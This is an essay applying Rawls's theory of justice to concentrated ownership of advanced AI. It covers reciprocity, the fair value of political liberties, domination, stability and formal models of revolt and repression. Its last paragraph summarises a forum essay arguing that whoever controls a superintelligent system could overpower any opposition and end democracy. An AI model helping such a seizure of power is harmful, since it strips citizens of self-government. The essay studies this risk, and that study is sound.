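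If living without work is free riding, the charge also applies to the owners. A founder can reply that she took risks and spent years building the company, but that defense isn't available to her grandson, who inherits the shares and surfs off Malibu on the dividends. He receives far more from the cooperation of others than any claimant does, and he depends on courts and police to keep it. In his footnote, Rawls denies the surfer public funds but doesn't mention dividends. But a government that sent the claimant to look for work and left the grandson alone would need some justification other than reciprocity.

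## Equal political rights and the power to use them

A state could pay all citizens a comfortable income from AI while leaving them almost no say over the law, including the law that sets the payment. Rawls thought that justice requires protecting people's say in politics separately from their income, and that equal votes alone are not enough to protect it.

### Why Rawls wanted more than equal votes

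Rawls distinguishes a liberty from its worth to the person who has it. A cleaner and the owner of a television station have the same legal right to speak, but the owner can do far more with it. Rawls accepts this inequality for most liberties. In Lecture VIII of *Political Liberalism*, he argues that the difference principle compensates the cleaner, because she has more means of using her liberties than the poorest would have under any other rules. He makes an exception for the political liberties, such as the rights to vote and to run for office, which must keep their fair value. This means that similarly able and motivated citizens must have roughly equal chances of influence.

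Fair value doesn't require equal influence. A good speaker may win more arguments than a bad one, and someone who attends every meeting may achieve more than someone who stays home. In section 36 of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls expects only a small fraction of citizens to spend much of their time on politics, but he wants that fraction to come more or less equally from every part of society.

His main reason for the exception is that influence over law-making is limited. He compares the political process to a public facility with limited space, where people with more money can band together and exclude people with less. For example, a lobbyist who fills a minister's diary keeps other people from getting a meeting. Most other liberties are different, in that a rich believer can go on a pilgrimage without stopping a poor one from praying at home. Freiman, in *Equal Political Liberties*, calls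 effective political liberty a positional good, meaning that its value to one person depends on how much others have, and concludes that inequalities in it cannot benefit everyone.

A simple model shows why growth doesn't solve the problem. Suppose workers and owners of capital spend the same fraction of their incomes on politics, and each side's influence equals its share of the total spending. In the earlier example with an elasticity of 2, workers started with 60% of national income, so they start with 60% of the influence. Wages then rise 4.6-fold and capital income 46-fold. Workers can buy 4.6 times as much of everything else, but their share of influence falls to

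(60 × 4.6) / (60 × 4.6 + 40 × 46) = 13%

Workers are better placed in real politics because they also have votes, but Rawls didn't expect votes to correct the imbalance by themselves. He thought that wealthier people could come to control public debate, then gain more influence over legislation, and eventually carry the most weight on questions where they normally agree, which tend to be questions about their own advantages. They could then use the law to protect their position. He called universal suffrage "an insufficient counterpoise" because parties that depend on private contributions seldom propose measures that would fix this, and voters can choose only among the proposals in front of them. The AI industry's rival campaign networks fit this account fairly well, since they could still unite against a heavy tax on AI profits.

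### Three complaints about the same owners

Suppose ten families own all the advanced AI in a country and pay every adult 100,000 a year, more than most people earned when they had jobs. Elections are honest. But the parties depend on the families' money and computing systems, so they show the families every important bill in advance and drop the ones the families dislike. The laws are decent and most people are content.

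Rawls would object that the ten families have unfair influence, because an able and energetic citizen outside them has nothing like an equal chance of shaping the law.

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit would object that this is domination. Hamilton (2025) quotes his definition in *Digital Domination*: one person dominates another to the extent that they can interfere, with impunity and at will, in certain choices the other is in a position to make. They need not interfere. Pettit's example is a slave whose kindly master leaves him alone. The slave will probably still behave in ways that keep the master happy. Citizens might likewise hesitate to criticise the families who pay them.

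A third complaint is about social standing. In *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued that egalitarians should want not only a fair division of goods but also a society in which people relate as equals, an idea philosophers call relational equality. Niko Kolodny used this idea to defend democracy in *Rule Over None* (2014), arguing that when everyone has an equal opportunity to influence political decisions, those decisions don't place some people above others.

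*Automatic Authorities*, an essay by the philosopher Seth Lazar, applies this thought to AI. Lazar says that A has power over B when A can significantly affect B's interests, options, or beliefs and desires, but B can't do the same to A. Such a relationship is unequal even if A treats B well. He therefore asks what any use of power is for, how its holders exercise it, and who they are. During the Covid pandemic, for example, contact-tracing apps could work well on most phones only by using a protocol from Google and Apple. The companies chose a design that protected privacy but couldn't support manual contact tracing. Lazar leaves open whether they balanced privacy and public health correctly, but objects that the decision belonged to the health authorities of democratic countries.

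Some of these complaints can apply without the others. Suppose the law gave each member of the ten families a second vote but no other advantage. The families couldn't interfere with anyone at will, so there would be hardly any domination, but they would still have unfair influence and a higher official rank.

Estlund's *One Person, at Least One Vote?* discusses Rawls's view that John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people more votes "may be perfectly just" if it protected everyone's basic liberties better overall. A defender of the ten families could make the same argument for their power if they govern better than the public would. But Mill's extra votes were supposed to track competence under a public rule, while the families' influence comes from ownership and would last even if they governed badly. The 100,000 a year doesn't help their case either, because Rawls doesn't let income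 make up for lost liberty.

### Benevolent, removable and inactive owners

How much is left of each complaint depends on what the families are like and what citizens can do about them.

| Complaint | Owners are benevolent | Citizens can remove them | Owners never intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair influence | Survives | Survives in a weaker form | Barely survives |
| Domination | Survives | Mostly disappears | Survives |
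| Unequal standing | Survives | Mostly disappears | Depends on people's attitudes |

The families' benevolence doesn't answer any of the three complaints, because these concern the position the families hold, not what they do with it. It does answer a fourth, that the laws are bad, which may be the one most citizens care about. Someone could reasonably prefer life under the ten families to life under most governments in history. Lazar accepts that good results might outweigh his objections, but denies that they fully resolve them. Benevolence may also not last. He cites Twitter, where a change of leadership in 2022 showed how easily the intentions of the people running a platform can change.

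The power to remove the families is a much better answer to domination. If a majority of voters could take control of the AI companies at any election, and the families couldn't retaliate by stopping payments or slowing services, the families could no longer act with impunity. Citizens would also regain most of their equal standing. Lazar thinks an equal opportunity to shape the common rules is enough for social equality, even if people don't use it. He treats collective self-determination as a further value, which requires enough people to take part. A country that could remove the families but never considered it would have equality without much self-determination.

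Rawls's complaint is harder to answer this way. A prime minister also has more influence than a plumber, but in a fair system an able and ambitious plumber had a roughly equal chance of becoming prime minister, whereas she had no such chance of inheriting an AI company.

Citizens must also be able to remove the owners in practice. Hamilton argues that AI companies operate across borders and change so quickly that national governments have trouble holding them to account. Portuguese voters can't replace the owners of an American company, even if Portuguese elections are fair. They can press their government to use another supplier, but that protects them only if a good alternative exists.

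Suppose the families stop reading bills and leave parliament to govern, but could step in again whenever they liked. On Pettit's definition, they still dominate everyone else because they still have the power to interfere. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend a rival view, tie freedom to the risk of interference, so a power that nobody will ever use reduces freedom very little. That seems right if the families have truly lost interest, but less convincing if they would return as soon as someone proposed to tax them. Parliament might avoid the subject for that reason, and the lack of interference would then be evidence of the families' power.

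Little unfair influence remains in this version, since the families no longer crowd anyone out. But they would still have a better chance of influencing politics than other people if they tried, and fair value is about chances. Unequal standing depends more on how people behave. O'Neill, in *Liberty, Equality and Property-Owning Democracy*, quotes Rawls's warning that large inequalities can encourage deference and servility on one side and arrogance on the other. If ministers still consider what the families would think before they speak in public, citizens can see that the families rank above the ministers.

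Of the three complaints, domination supports premise 3 most directly, because Rawls's criterion of reciprocity already excludes terms that people accept only because others dominate them. The complaint applies even if the owners are benevolent or never use their power. But domination could be remedied without equal wealth, by giving people a real power to remove or overrule the owners. Premise 3 is therefore strongest where AI owners can also make themselves hard to remove.

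### Why protect the political liberties in particular?

Critics have long asked why only the political liberties should have their value guaranteed. *What is the Argument for the Fair Value of Political Liberty?* (2020) observes that Rawls never stated his reasoning clearly.

In *The ballot and the wallet*, Queralt and González-Ricoy report two objections from the philosopher Steven Wall. If political participation matters because it develops a sense of justice, families and workplaces may do that better. If it matters for self-respect, equal civil liberties and a fair share of wealth might be enough. Queralt and González-Ricoy add their own objection that equal influence need not produce just laws, since people can use it well or badly.

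In *Political Liberty*, Brennan argues against the view that people's lives are stunted unless they have equal rights to vote and run for office. One vote in a large country has almost no chance of changing the result. Brennan argues that, for most people, these rights are not valuable as a way to secure status, make government responsive or live autonomously. On this view, a citizen who gives up her vote for 100,000 a year has made an excellent bargain.

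Selling a vote for 1,000 is an excellent bargain for one person, but not for everyone at once. If 50 million voters did it, the buyers would get the whole legislature for 50 billion and could recover the money by changing the tax law. The value of a vote to the person who casts it is therefore a poor guide to the value of spreading votes widely. This reply shows that it would be dangerous for a small group to buy up most political influence, but not that everyone's influence has to be equal.

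Queralt and González-Ricoy offer a stronger argument for equality. They agree with the critics that several of Rawls's arguments fail. For instance, they think some people might reasonably trade political influence for income. They rely instead on self-respect and on the unusual features of political power, which reaches into almost every part of life, overrides the rules of employers and churches, and is backed by lawful physical force. It is also hard to escape, because leaving a country is expensive and the next country has laws too, whereas someone who dislikes her boss can look for another job. When wealth gives some people control of this power, as with the ten families, they no longer need to persuade the rest, however generous they may be. Everyone else loses their standing as people who are owed reasons.

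Advanced AI makes it harder to treat politics as a special case. A company whose systems did most of a society's cognitive work could also have pervasive power that was hard to escape, even though it couldn't put anyone in prison. A citizen might have a legal right to start a business but be unable to compete without the company's computers. Layman argues that the reasons for guaranteeing the worth of political liberties also apply to economic liberties, and that guaranteeing the worth of economic liberties would require aggressive taxation and redistribution. Thomas (2017), in *The Demands of Democratic Ownership*, questions whether the guarantee should extend to all liberties.

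Rawls rejected a wider guarantee as irrational, superfluous or divisive, depending on how it was understood. Equal worth for religious liberty, for example, could require the state to give extra money to people whose faith demands magnificent temples. Access to computing is less likely to cause such disputes, because it is useful to people with very different life plans. His objection therefore leaves some room for guaranteeing access to AI as well as political influence, although a generous social minimum might already cover AI access.

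### Could strict rules keep wealth out of politics?

A government could try to stop AI owners from turning wealth into political influence, without changing who owns AI. O'Neill thinks such "insulation" might work. A state with very unequal ownership could limit campaign donations, publicly fund political parties, provide forums for debate and ban companies from spending on politics. O'Neill finds Rawls inconsistent here. Rawls proposed similar measures when socialists complained that equal liberties were merely formal, yet later denied that welfare-state capitalism, which leaves capital in few hands and redistributes income afterwards, could secure the fair value of political liberties. O'Neill thinks this denial depends on a controversial claim in political sociology, that economic power always brings political power. He also notes that the law defines what ownership includes, so it could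 let someone own a company without the right to spend the company's money on elections.

According to *Property-Owning Democracy and the Demands of Justice* (Williamson and O'Neill, 2009), Rawls's last book on justice bases its case for spreading capital widely mainly on the fair value of the political liberties. If politics can be insulated from wealth, that case loses its main support.

Rawls suggested paying parties out of taxes, perhaps in proportion to their votes in recent elections. In Lecture VIII he argued that campaign finance rules are compatible with free speech if they don't restrict the content of speech, don't burden any group unduly, and suit their purpose. He thought a ban on large donations could meet these conditions. But in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the US Supreme Court struck down limits on campaign spending and rejected the aim of making citizens' voices more equal,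 a decision Rawls found "profoundly dismaying". Insulating politics from private wealth in the United States would therefore require the court to change its mind or the constitution to be amended.

Strict campaign finance rules could have stopped the large donations that paid for most of the AI industry's campaigning in 2026. But the ten families wouldn't need to donate to have influence. No campaign law can stop a finance minister from worrying that the families will build their next data centre abroad. If the tax office and the courts run on the families' systems, officials will understand the risks of a dispute without anyone making a threat. The earlier evidence from Germany also suggests that donations are only part of the problem.

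Lazar argues that search engines have no neutral way to decide what to show people, and that AI assistants will have even more power because they select, condense and narrate information. Ordinary campaign rules don't cover an assistant's answer to a voter's question about a tax, because it is neither an advertisement nor a donation. A rule against biased answers would have to judge what the assistant said, which seems to conflict with Rawls's condition about content. The government could instead require companies to publish the instructions they give their models. This would reveal bias written into the instructions, but not bias that arose unintentionally during training.

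Companies can also make rules without going through parliament. Lazar describes how software can remove an option, for instance by disabling a leased car when the driver misses a payment. An AI supplier that refuses certain requests sets a rule for all its users. Lobbying laws don't cover this, because the company doesn't have to ask a legislator for anything.

The rules are also vulnerable to the influence they are supposed to control, because legislators who already depend on the ten families would have to pass them, enforce them and close the loopholes. A country would be much more likely to succeed if it acted before its legislators became dependent. Freiman raises a different worry, that egalitarian remedies may make the capture of government worse, because a state strong enough to control the ten families would give more power to anyone who captured it.

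A defender of insulation could ask for wider rules. The law could require AI companies to serve all customers on equal terms, give long notice before withdrawing a service, and let outsiders inspect their assistants for bias. The government could also run its own computers. O'Neill's point about property supports all this, because the idea of ownership doesn't guarantee a right to cut off a newspaper. But each rule takes away part of the owners' control. If a government went far enough, wealth would still be concentrated but control would not, because the families would have something like Amazon's shares in Anthropic, which bring in money but carry no votes. The proposal is plausible in that form, though it changes ownership much more than a limit on donations would.

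O'Neill thinks a just society requires more than insulating politics. He imagines a small elite that makes every decision about investment and production while taxes and transfers equalise everyone's income. Transfers can't redistribute the elite's power or status, and people who live on them may come to see themselves as passive beneficiaries. Since the difference principle covers positions of authority and the social bases of self-respect as well as income, he concludes that the principle requires more widely shared control of productive resources, even if fair value does not. Edmundson (2014) goes further in *Fair Value of Political Liberty and Ownership of the Means of Production*, arguing that fair value itself requires public ownership of the means of production. But Rawls warned that under public ownership, political parties would need protection from the government's bureaucracy.

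## What Rawls means by a stable society

Premise 4 is that institutions lose citizens' willing support when they fail to meet the standard of reciprocity. Rawls's detailed account of where willing support comes from makes the premise plausible. But a society can be stable without much willing support, which limits what the premise can prove.

### Three reasons to hand over power

A government that loses an election may leave office for different reasons, and the handover looks the same in each case. The army might otherwise remove it. Its supporters and opponents might be about equally strong, so that neither side wants to risk a fight. Or its members might think that people who lose a fair election ought to go.

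In the weakest sense, a regime is stable if it lasts. Fear, habit or the lack of an alternative can keep even an unjust regime in place for centuries. Rawls calls an arrangement a modus vivendi when the parties keep the peace only because neither can safely break it. Basu (2021), in *Cooperative Capacities of the Rational*, quotes Rawls's comparison of a modus vivendi to a treaty between two states whose interests conflict. Each state keeps the treaty but is ready to pursue its goals at the other's expense if conditions change.

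Stability for the right reasons is much more demanding. According to Chung in *The Well-Ordered Society under Crisis*, it exists when all citizens follow a conception of justice out of their own sense of justice, accept it for reasons they share as free and equal citizens, and know that everyone else does too. Chung calls this highly idealised, and no existing country meets the definition. So premise 4 is best read as a claim about degree. People obey liberal institutions out of some mixture of fear, interest and conviction, and unfair terms would weaken the conviction.

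### How just institutions create support

In sections 70 to 75 of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls describes how a person could grow up to support just institutions, a process he sums up in three psychological laws. A child whose parents plainly love her comes to love them. Later she joins a school, a team or a workplace. If its arrangements are just and everyone knows it, she comes to like and trust the other members as she sees them do their part. Finally, once she recognises that she and the people she cares about benefit from just institutions, she acquires a sense of justice, a settled wish to act on the principles behind them.

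These laws also reinforce one another. Someone with a strong sense of justice does her share more reliably, so others trust her more. Parents who are confident of their own worth are more likely to show their children love. Rawls therefore expected a just society to become more stable over time, up to some limit. The same reasoning suggests that an unjust society could lose support, with each loss leading to more, though he says less about that.

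On this account, people become loyal when others evidently intend to act for their good. Rawls uses this point against utilitarianism, the view that institutions should maximise total or average well-being. If the better-off justify their gains by saying that they outweigh the losses of the worse-off, he thinks it would be surprising if the worse-off responded with friendly feelings. AI owners who defended their position only by pointing to faster growth would be making the same kind of argument.

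The effect on citizens' sense of justice is harder to predict when everyone gains. Suppose the ten families who own all the advanced AI pay every adult 100,000 a year. Each citizen then benefits from the system, as the last of the three laws requires, but the law also requires that the institutions be just and that everyone know it. The payment could strengthen a citizen's sense of justice if she sees it as her share under fair rules, but she may feel no loyalty if she thinks the families are paying her to keep quiet.

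*Difficulties in nurturing a sense of justice* objects that Rawls shows only how one person develops a sense of justice in a society where everyone else already has one. He therefore largely assumes what he needed to explain, which is how citizens in general acquire it. The objection also weakens premise 4, because an account of how one newcomer learns from neighbours who are already just doesn't show how quickly a whole population would stop caring about justice. Rawls himself called his theory primitive and claimed only that his principles were stable enough.

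He also suggested that natural selection may have produced the capacity for a sense of justice, because long-lived creatures who depend on one another benefit from treating each other fairly. If AI ended much of that dependence, the capacity would remain, because evolution is slow. But owners and workers would have fewer occasions to use it with each other.

### Agreement among people who disagree

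Rawls later decided that an inconsistency in *A Theory of Justice* required a new argument for stability, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls (1921—2002)*. The book described a society whose members largely shared their basic moral beliefs, but free people come to hold many different religions and philosophies. In *Political Liberalism*, Rawls (2005) therefore looked for an overlapping consensus, in which people with different outlooks endorse the same political conception of justice, each for their own reasons.

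For example, a Christian might support help for the poor because of the parable of the Good Samaritan, and an atheist might support it because she thinks equal citizens owe it to one another. Each can also defend the policy in political terms that the other accepts. Rawls thought that Catholicism since the Second Vatican Council, and much of Protestantism, Judaism and Islam, could support constitutional democracy.

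As Basu describes Rawls's account, such a consensus can begin when hostile groups accept democracy because it is better than civil war. If its institutions then work well for long enough, people get used to compromise, see others compromising too, and begin to trust one another. Eventually they support the institutions on principle. Premise 4 concerns the reverse process. If citizens repeatedly watched legislators drop popular bills because the ten families disliked them, they would have less reason to regard the institutions as fair and might start to see compromise as giving in.

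### Why citizens need to trust one another

People with a sense of justice may still break the rules if they expect others to. Suppose complying means paying taxes honestly and accepting election defeats, and a citizen's payoffs are as follows.

| | Others comply | Others do not |
|---|---|---|
| She complies | 3 | 0 |
| She defects | 2 | 2 |

If p is the chance that others comply, complying is worth 3p on average and defecting is worth 2. She complies only if 3p > 2, so p must exceed 2/3.

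Rawls distinguished the temptation to cheat people who are acting fairly from the fear that they will cheat first. This game removes the temptation, since a citizen who trusts the others does best by complying, but the fear remains. (An egoist might get 4 by cheating honest people, and trust would only encourage him.) Lister compares fair sharing among committed people to a stag hunt, in which hunters catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts, while each could catch a hare alone. Hobbes's solution was a sovereign strong enough to punish anyone who left. Rawls hoped that people would stay mostly because they shared a sense of justice and this was public knowledge.

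Suppose AI owners capture the rules, and the reward for mutual compliance falls from 3 to 2.5 because they take more of the benefit. A citizen then complies only if 2.5p > 2, so the threshold rises to 0.8. Someone who thinks there is a 75% chance that others will comply would have complied before but will now defect, even though her estimate hasn't changed. If she realises that others face the same choice, her estimate will probably fall too.

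The numbers are invented, but they show how unfair rules could reduce compliance without making anyone less moral. The effect depends on how confident citizens are in one another at the start. If they were 95% sure that others would comply, the same capture would change nobody's behaviour.

Chung studies a harsher case, in which two officials must agree on a constitutional amendment and one of them may secretly want to impose his own doctrine on everyone. Suppose that, for the honest official, a just agreement is worth 3, getting her own way is worth 1, deadlock is worth 0, and subjugation is worth -4. Even if a reasonable partner would cooperate, she should cooperate only when the chance that her partner is unreasonable is below a third. Chung proves that this threshold is always below one half, as long as the loss from subjugation is larger than the gain from a just agreement. A small number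 of AI owners could therefore badly damage trust if enough officials seemed to be working for them.

Rawls wanted judges, legislators and candidates to defend their positions on fundamental questions with public reasons, which other free and equal citizens could accept. *Rational reasonableness* argues that this helps reassure citizens that others will return their cooperation. But *Public Reason's Chaos Theorem* points out that people can also use public reasons to argue for their private interests. An AI company that wants a tax exemption can talk about national security and cheaper medicine, and what it says may be true. In Chung's model, public reason fails completely as a signal, because dishonest officials can use it as easily as honest ones.

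Chung also examines a proposal by the philosophers Brian Kogelmann and Stephen Stich that officials can prove their sincerity by learning other people's religions and philosophies well enough to give reasons that appeal to each. Someone who was only pretending would find this too much effort. Chung finds that the proposal works better than public reason but has serious limits. AI would probably add another. A language model can write a Catholic, a Buddhist and a socialist case for the same tax exemption in under a minute, so giving such reasons would no longer be strong evidence of sincerity.

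### Rawls's list of stabilising institutions

In his introduction to the 1996 paperback edition of *Political Liberalism*, Rawls listed institutions that he thought stability for the right reasons requires:

- public financing of elections, and ways of making information about policy available to the public
- fair equality of opportunity, especially in education and training
- a decent distribution of income and wealth
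- society as employer of last resort, through government or other policies
- basic health care for all

Advanced AI need not threaten health care, and could make it much cheaper. The wealth it produces could also fund a decent distribution of income, if AI's owners allowed the government to tax them. Public financing of elections would leave the owners' other sources of influence in place. Education could continue, though training people for good positions is less useful when there are few of them. The job guarantee is the hardest to preserve, because a government can't create useful work for people just by spending money when machines do all of it better.

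Rawls cared about jobs because, he wrote, people without long-term security and the opportunity for meaningful work lose their self-respect and the sense that they are "members of society and not simply caught up in it". He thought this led to self-hatred, bitterness and resentment. Those feelings could undermine support for institutions, since a person who feels that society has no place for her has little reason to defend its courts.

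Udell (2018) points out in *Rawls, Libertarianism, and the Employment Problem* that Rawls never built this concern into his theory. *A Theory of Justice* mentions full employment once, in passing, and Rawls discusses the job guarantee only briefly, near the end of his career. Udell thinks Rawls simply adopted the idea of full employment from the economics of his day. Udell would add employment to the primary goods, so that the parties in the original position would choose a principle guaranteeing work to anyone who wants it.

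Similar views are common in the debate about AI. Covit, in *Work in the Age of AI*, notes that Italy's postwar constitution describes the country as a democratic republic founded on labour, and argues that transfers cannot replace the purpose people find in work. Covit reports a proposal by Oren Cass, of the think tank American Compass, to subsidise low wages so that work pays. This could help a good deal while AI leaves most people with jobs that are worth something. But the worker in the earlier example earned only 40 cents an hour from her lesson plans once computing became cheap. To raise her pay to $20 an hour, the government would have to provide 98% of it. She would know that nearly all her pay was a transfer she received on condition that she worked, and this would probably do little for her self-respect.

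The best reply to all this is the Aristotelian Principle, which Rawls sets out in section 65 of *A Theory of Justice*. It holds that people enjoy using their developed abilities, and enjoy it more as the activity becomes more complex. Someone who can play both chess and checkers, for example, will generally prefer chess. The principle doesn't favour any particular kind of activity or require that the activity be paid. Rawls adds that people take pleasure in seeing others use their skills well, so a choir or an amateur chess club can provide recognition as well as enjoyment. Chess is an encouraging example because people still play it, even though computers have beaten the best human players for decades.

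But a chess club can't provide everything Rawls wanted from work. He worried about people's sense of belonging to *society*, and a valued club member can still feel that the country would run just as well without them. Unpaid work that other people rely on, such as raising children, meets this worry better. Much also depends on custom. Retired people usually don't feel disgraced by not having a job, because no one expects them to work, and a society in which hardly anyone worked might come to treat all adults the same way.

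Rawls's account of the emotions also suggests that losing work is not enough to produce resentment. He distinguished resentment from anger because resentment involves the belief that someone has violated a principle of justice. A bookkeeper who loses her job to a machine may grieve for it even if she helped to make the rules that allowed this, but she has grounds for resentment if she thinks the owners wrote them. Control over the rules may therefore matter more for stability than work does.

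### Stability without a shared sense of justice

Some critics think Rawls exaggerated how much shared justice a society needs. The American philosopher Gerald Gaus argued in Cato Unbound (2011) that liberals had already learned not to build a state on what they took to be God's will, and should now learn the same lesson about their supposed knowledge of justice. On his view, the basic rules must be ones that every free and equal person has reason to endorse, but the reasons can differ. PPE Society's *Jerry Gaus* describes how he came to regard agreement on principles of justice as an unrealistic expectation. By 2016 he was defending an open society that "forsakes a collective ideal of justice", a phrase that Neufeld and Watson quote in *The Tyranny—or the Democracy—of the Ideal?*

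This differs from an overlapping consensus, in which people share a conception of justice but have different deeper reasons for it. For Gaus, a libertarian founder and a socialist nurse could support the same courts and elections while disagreeing completely about who deserves the income from AI. If he is right, institutions that fail Rawls's test of reciprocity could keep a good deal of willing support. The nurse would still need some reason of her own to endorse the rules. A payment of 100,000 a year might be enough, but it would be a weak reason if the owners could stop paying whenever they liked.

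Basu also challenges Rawls, arguing that self-interest can keep a democracy stable even when power changes hands. Citizens accept a defeat because they expect to do better over their lifetimes under democracy than without it. They defend other people's rights because they may need others to defend theirs. Anyone who wants to overthrow the system needs many supporters, and will struggle to find them while most citizens expect one another to resist. Rawls's comparison with a treaty is therefore misleading, because citizens of a democracy create a government above themselves, while states that sign a treaty do not.

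This is a strong reply to the idea that democracy collapses once people stop acting on principle, but it depends on conditions that concentrated ownership of AI could remove. People can tolerate losing an election if they might win the next one, but much less so if the ten families get their way whoever wins. The families' power would also grow through their businesses whoever won elections, which makes them rather like the states in Rawls's treaty. If AI could replace soldiers and officials, a small group might no longer need many supporters to overthrow the system.

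### Unjust institutions that last

The main difficulty for premise 4 is that people may continue to obey an institution they have stopped supporting. Rawls's three laws describe how citizens come to support just institutions, and it doesn't follow that citizens bring down unjust ones. Slavery and hereditary rule lasted for centuries. People who have lost faith in their government may evade taxes, stop voting or complain at home.

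The need for assurance can even protect an unjust order. Suppose speaking out against the government is worth 3 to a citizen if enough others join in and 0 if they don't, while staying silent is worth 2. As before, she speaks out only if she thinks the chance that enough others will join her, p, exceeds 2/3. If the government punishes isolated critics, so that speaking out alone is worth −3, she speaks out only if 3p − 3(1 − p) > 2, which raises the threshold to 5/6. Now suppose the government punishes nobody but pays citizens enough to make silence worth 2.5. The threshold is again 5/6, so in this example the payments discourage speaking out as much as the punishment does.

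AI could help a government use both. Monitoring software could identify critics before they found one another. People who suspected this would hide their opinions, so everyone would underestimate how many others agreed with them. Automated production could pay for generous incomes. The government would also depend less on reluctant officials and soldiers. An order that most people privately disliked might therefore last longer with advanced AI.

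So premise 4 supports the conclusion that liberal institutions may survive in form without willing support, which is weaker than the prediction that they will collapse. Elections would take place and courts would sit, but citizens would go along with them because the payments were good, because resistance seemed hopeless, or because they could imagine nothing better. This conclusion is more plausible but harder to test, since decades of peaceful elections would not refute it. A test would have to look at whether people trust the courts, pay taxes they could evade, and accept defeats they could resist.

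Someone who cares only about peace and prosperity might not mind if a country's institutions survived only in form. But Rawls noticed that many unconstitutional acts by parliaments and chief executives carry no ordinary legal penalty, and concluded that constitutional government depends partly on what leaders think is morally permissible. If a president ignored a court ruling against the ten families, the judges could not make him obey. They would need officials who refused to go along with him and citizens who cared enough to object, and there might be few of either in such a country.

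## Whether concentrated AI ownership would destabilise liberal institutions

Premise 5 is that liberal institutions need citizens' willing support. Many economists and political scientists explain the survival of democracy without mentioning such support. On their view, rich people put up with elections and taxes because the alternatives would be worse for them. If that is right, stability depends less on what citizens think of AI owners than on what citizens could do to them.

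### Democracy as a promise to keep paying

Acemoglu and Robinson, in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), give the best-known account of this kind. In their model a rich elite governs at first, and everyone else can obey or revolt. Let t be the share of national income that goes to the rich, and m the share of output that a revolution would destroy. If the poor obey, they live on 1 − t. If they revolt, they take over whatever survives, which is 1 − m. In the simplest form of the model, revolt therefore pays when

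1 − m > 1 − t, or t > m

With a national income of 100, three cases look like this:

| t | m | Poor's income if they obey | Poor's income if they revolt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 60 | 50 | No revolt |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 20 | 50 | Revolt threatens, so the rich concede |
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 20 | 5 | No threat, and no need to concede |

In the second case, the rich can prevent a revolution by raising the poor's income from 20 to 50. If the rich are 1% of the population and collecting taxes wastes nothing, a 38% tax on all incomes, with the revenue shared equally among everyone, is just enough. Real taxes do waste something, and if no tax rate can raise the poor's income to 50, the model predicts a revolution whatever the rich offer.

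The poor also have to believe the offer, and this is the central problem in the book. Organising a revolt is hard because each person would rather let others take the risks. Movements sometimes overcome this by rewarding people who join, as the Vietnamese communists did when they gave land to peasants who helped them. But mass movements lose strength quickly, so the threat of revolt comes and goes.

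Suppose the poor can revolt only one year in five, perhaps during a recession. The rich promise to pay them 30 every year, but will have no reason to pay once the recession ends. Even if the rich gave up their entire income in the crisis year, the poor would have 100 that year and 20 in each of the other four, an average of 36. Revolution would give them 50 every year. Democracy solves the problem because it lets the poor set taxes even in years when they cannot revolt. On this account, elites extended the vote because the poor would not have believed any other promise.

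The same reasoning explains coups. Redistribution gives the rich a motive to overthrow a democracy, and they may not believe voters who promise to tax them less. In *A Theory of Political Transitions*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2001) conclude that very unequal societies are less likely to keep democracy once they have it. They add in their book that democracy is in more danger when the elite's property is easy to tax, as land is. A data centre is like land in that its owner can't quickly move it abroad, but a company can easily move model weights.

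### Upheaval or quiet oligarchy

Advanced AI could raise both t and m. It raises t if income moves from wages to capital. Acemoglu and Robinson also use m to represent the difficulty of organising a revolt, which surveillance would increase. Dependence on AI could raise m too, because it would make revolt more destructive. Burning down a data centre, for example, might also shut down the local hospital.

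If t rises before m, the model predicts unrest, followed by concessions or revolution. If m rises as fast as t, it predicts that the rich will stop conceding and the result will be a quiet oligarchy. AI could even lower m, because revolutionaries could run an automated factory without its engineers, provided the owners had not locked or deleted the software.

Citizens of existing democracies don't need to revolt to get redistribution, because they can vote for it. Owners would have to abolish elections or make them ineffective to reach the third case. A high m makes doing so safer for owners, since citizens would have no good way to punish them.

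*Automation and Repression* (Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr, 2026) extends the model to automation. Each worker must decide whether to join a revolt without knowing how strong the regime is. As machines take over more tasks, the gain from a successful revolt grows relative to the wage that a worker would give up. A state acting for the owners of capital can respond by holding automation back, funding public services that rebels would lose, or using repression. The Roman emperor Vespasian reportedly held automation back when he rewarded an engineer for a cheap way to move columns but refused to use it, so that poor labourers would still have work.

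The cost of buying workers off grows with automation, whereas repression costs a fixed share of output. More automation therefore favours repression. One set of illustrative numbers in the paper shows how this works once machines do everything. Repression uses up 65% of output but gives the regime a 95% chance of surviving each period. Redistribution takes only 50%, but the regime's chance of survival is about 62%. The owners compare what they can expect to keep:

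- Repression: 0.95 × 0.35 = 0.33
- Redistribution: 0.62 × 0.50 = 0.31

The owners choose repression, even though it consumes nearly two-thirds of output. Acemoglu and colleagues note that AI could also make repression cheaper. If its cost fell to 30% of output, the owners could expect to keep 0.67, and the choice would no longer be close. The result reverses if repression is expensive enough, since at 70% of output it would leave the owners with only about 0.29. It also reverses if the threat of revolt is very weak, because a little redistribution is then enough. In an extension that begins with a democracy, capital accumulation eventually leads owners to support a coup.

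These results come from a model, and historical outcomes have been more varied. Acemoglu and colleagues mention that Mexico's government repressed miners who feared losing their jobs to machines, while American authorities responded to the coal strikes of 1902 and 1943 by finding new ways to compensate workers. Their main model also assumes that the state acts for all owners of capital together, which is much of what has to be shown to establish premise 2. The AI companies that financed opposing campaigns in 2026 were far less united than this assumption requires.

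*By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy*, an essay on an internet forum, takes the third case to its extreme. It argues that whoever controls a superintelligent system could defeat any opposition, including the army, so democracy would survive only with that person's permission. Readers replied that several rival systems might check one another, and that Oppenheimer did not use the atomic bomb to take over the country. The essay allows that the end of democracy might be avoided in two ways. AI might improve slowly while many people control it, with no new system able to overpower all the copies of the last one. Or the AI might refuse orders to violate civil liberties. Such an AI would serve the same purpose as a soldier who won't fire on a crowd, but it would give a great deal of power to the people who trained it.

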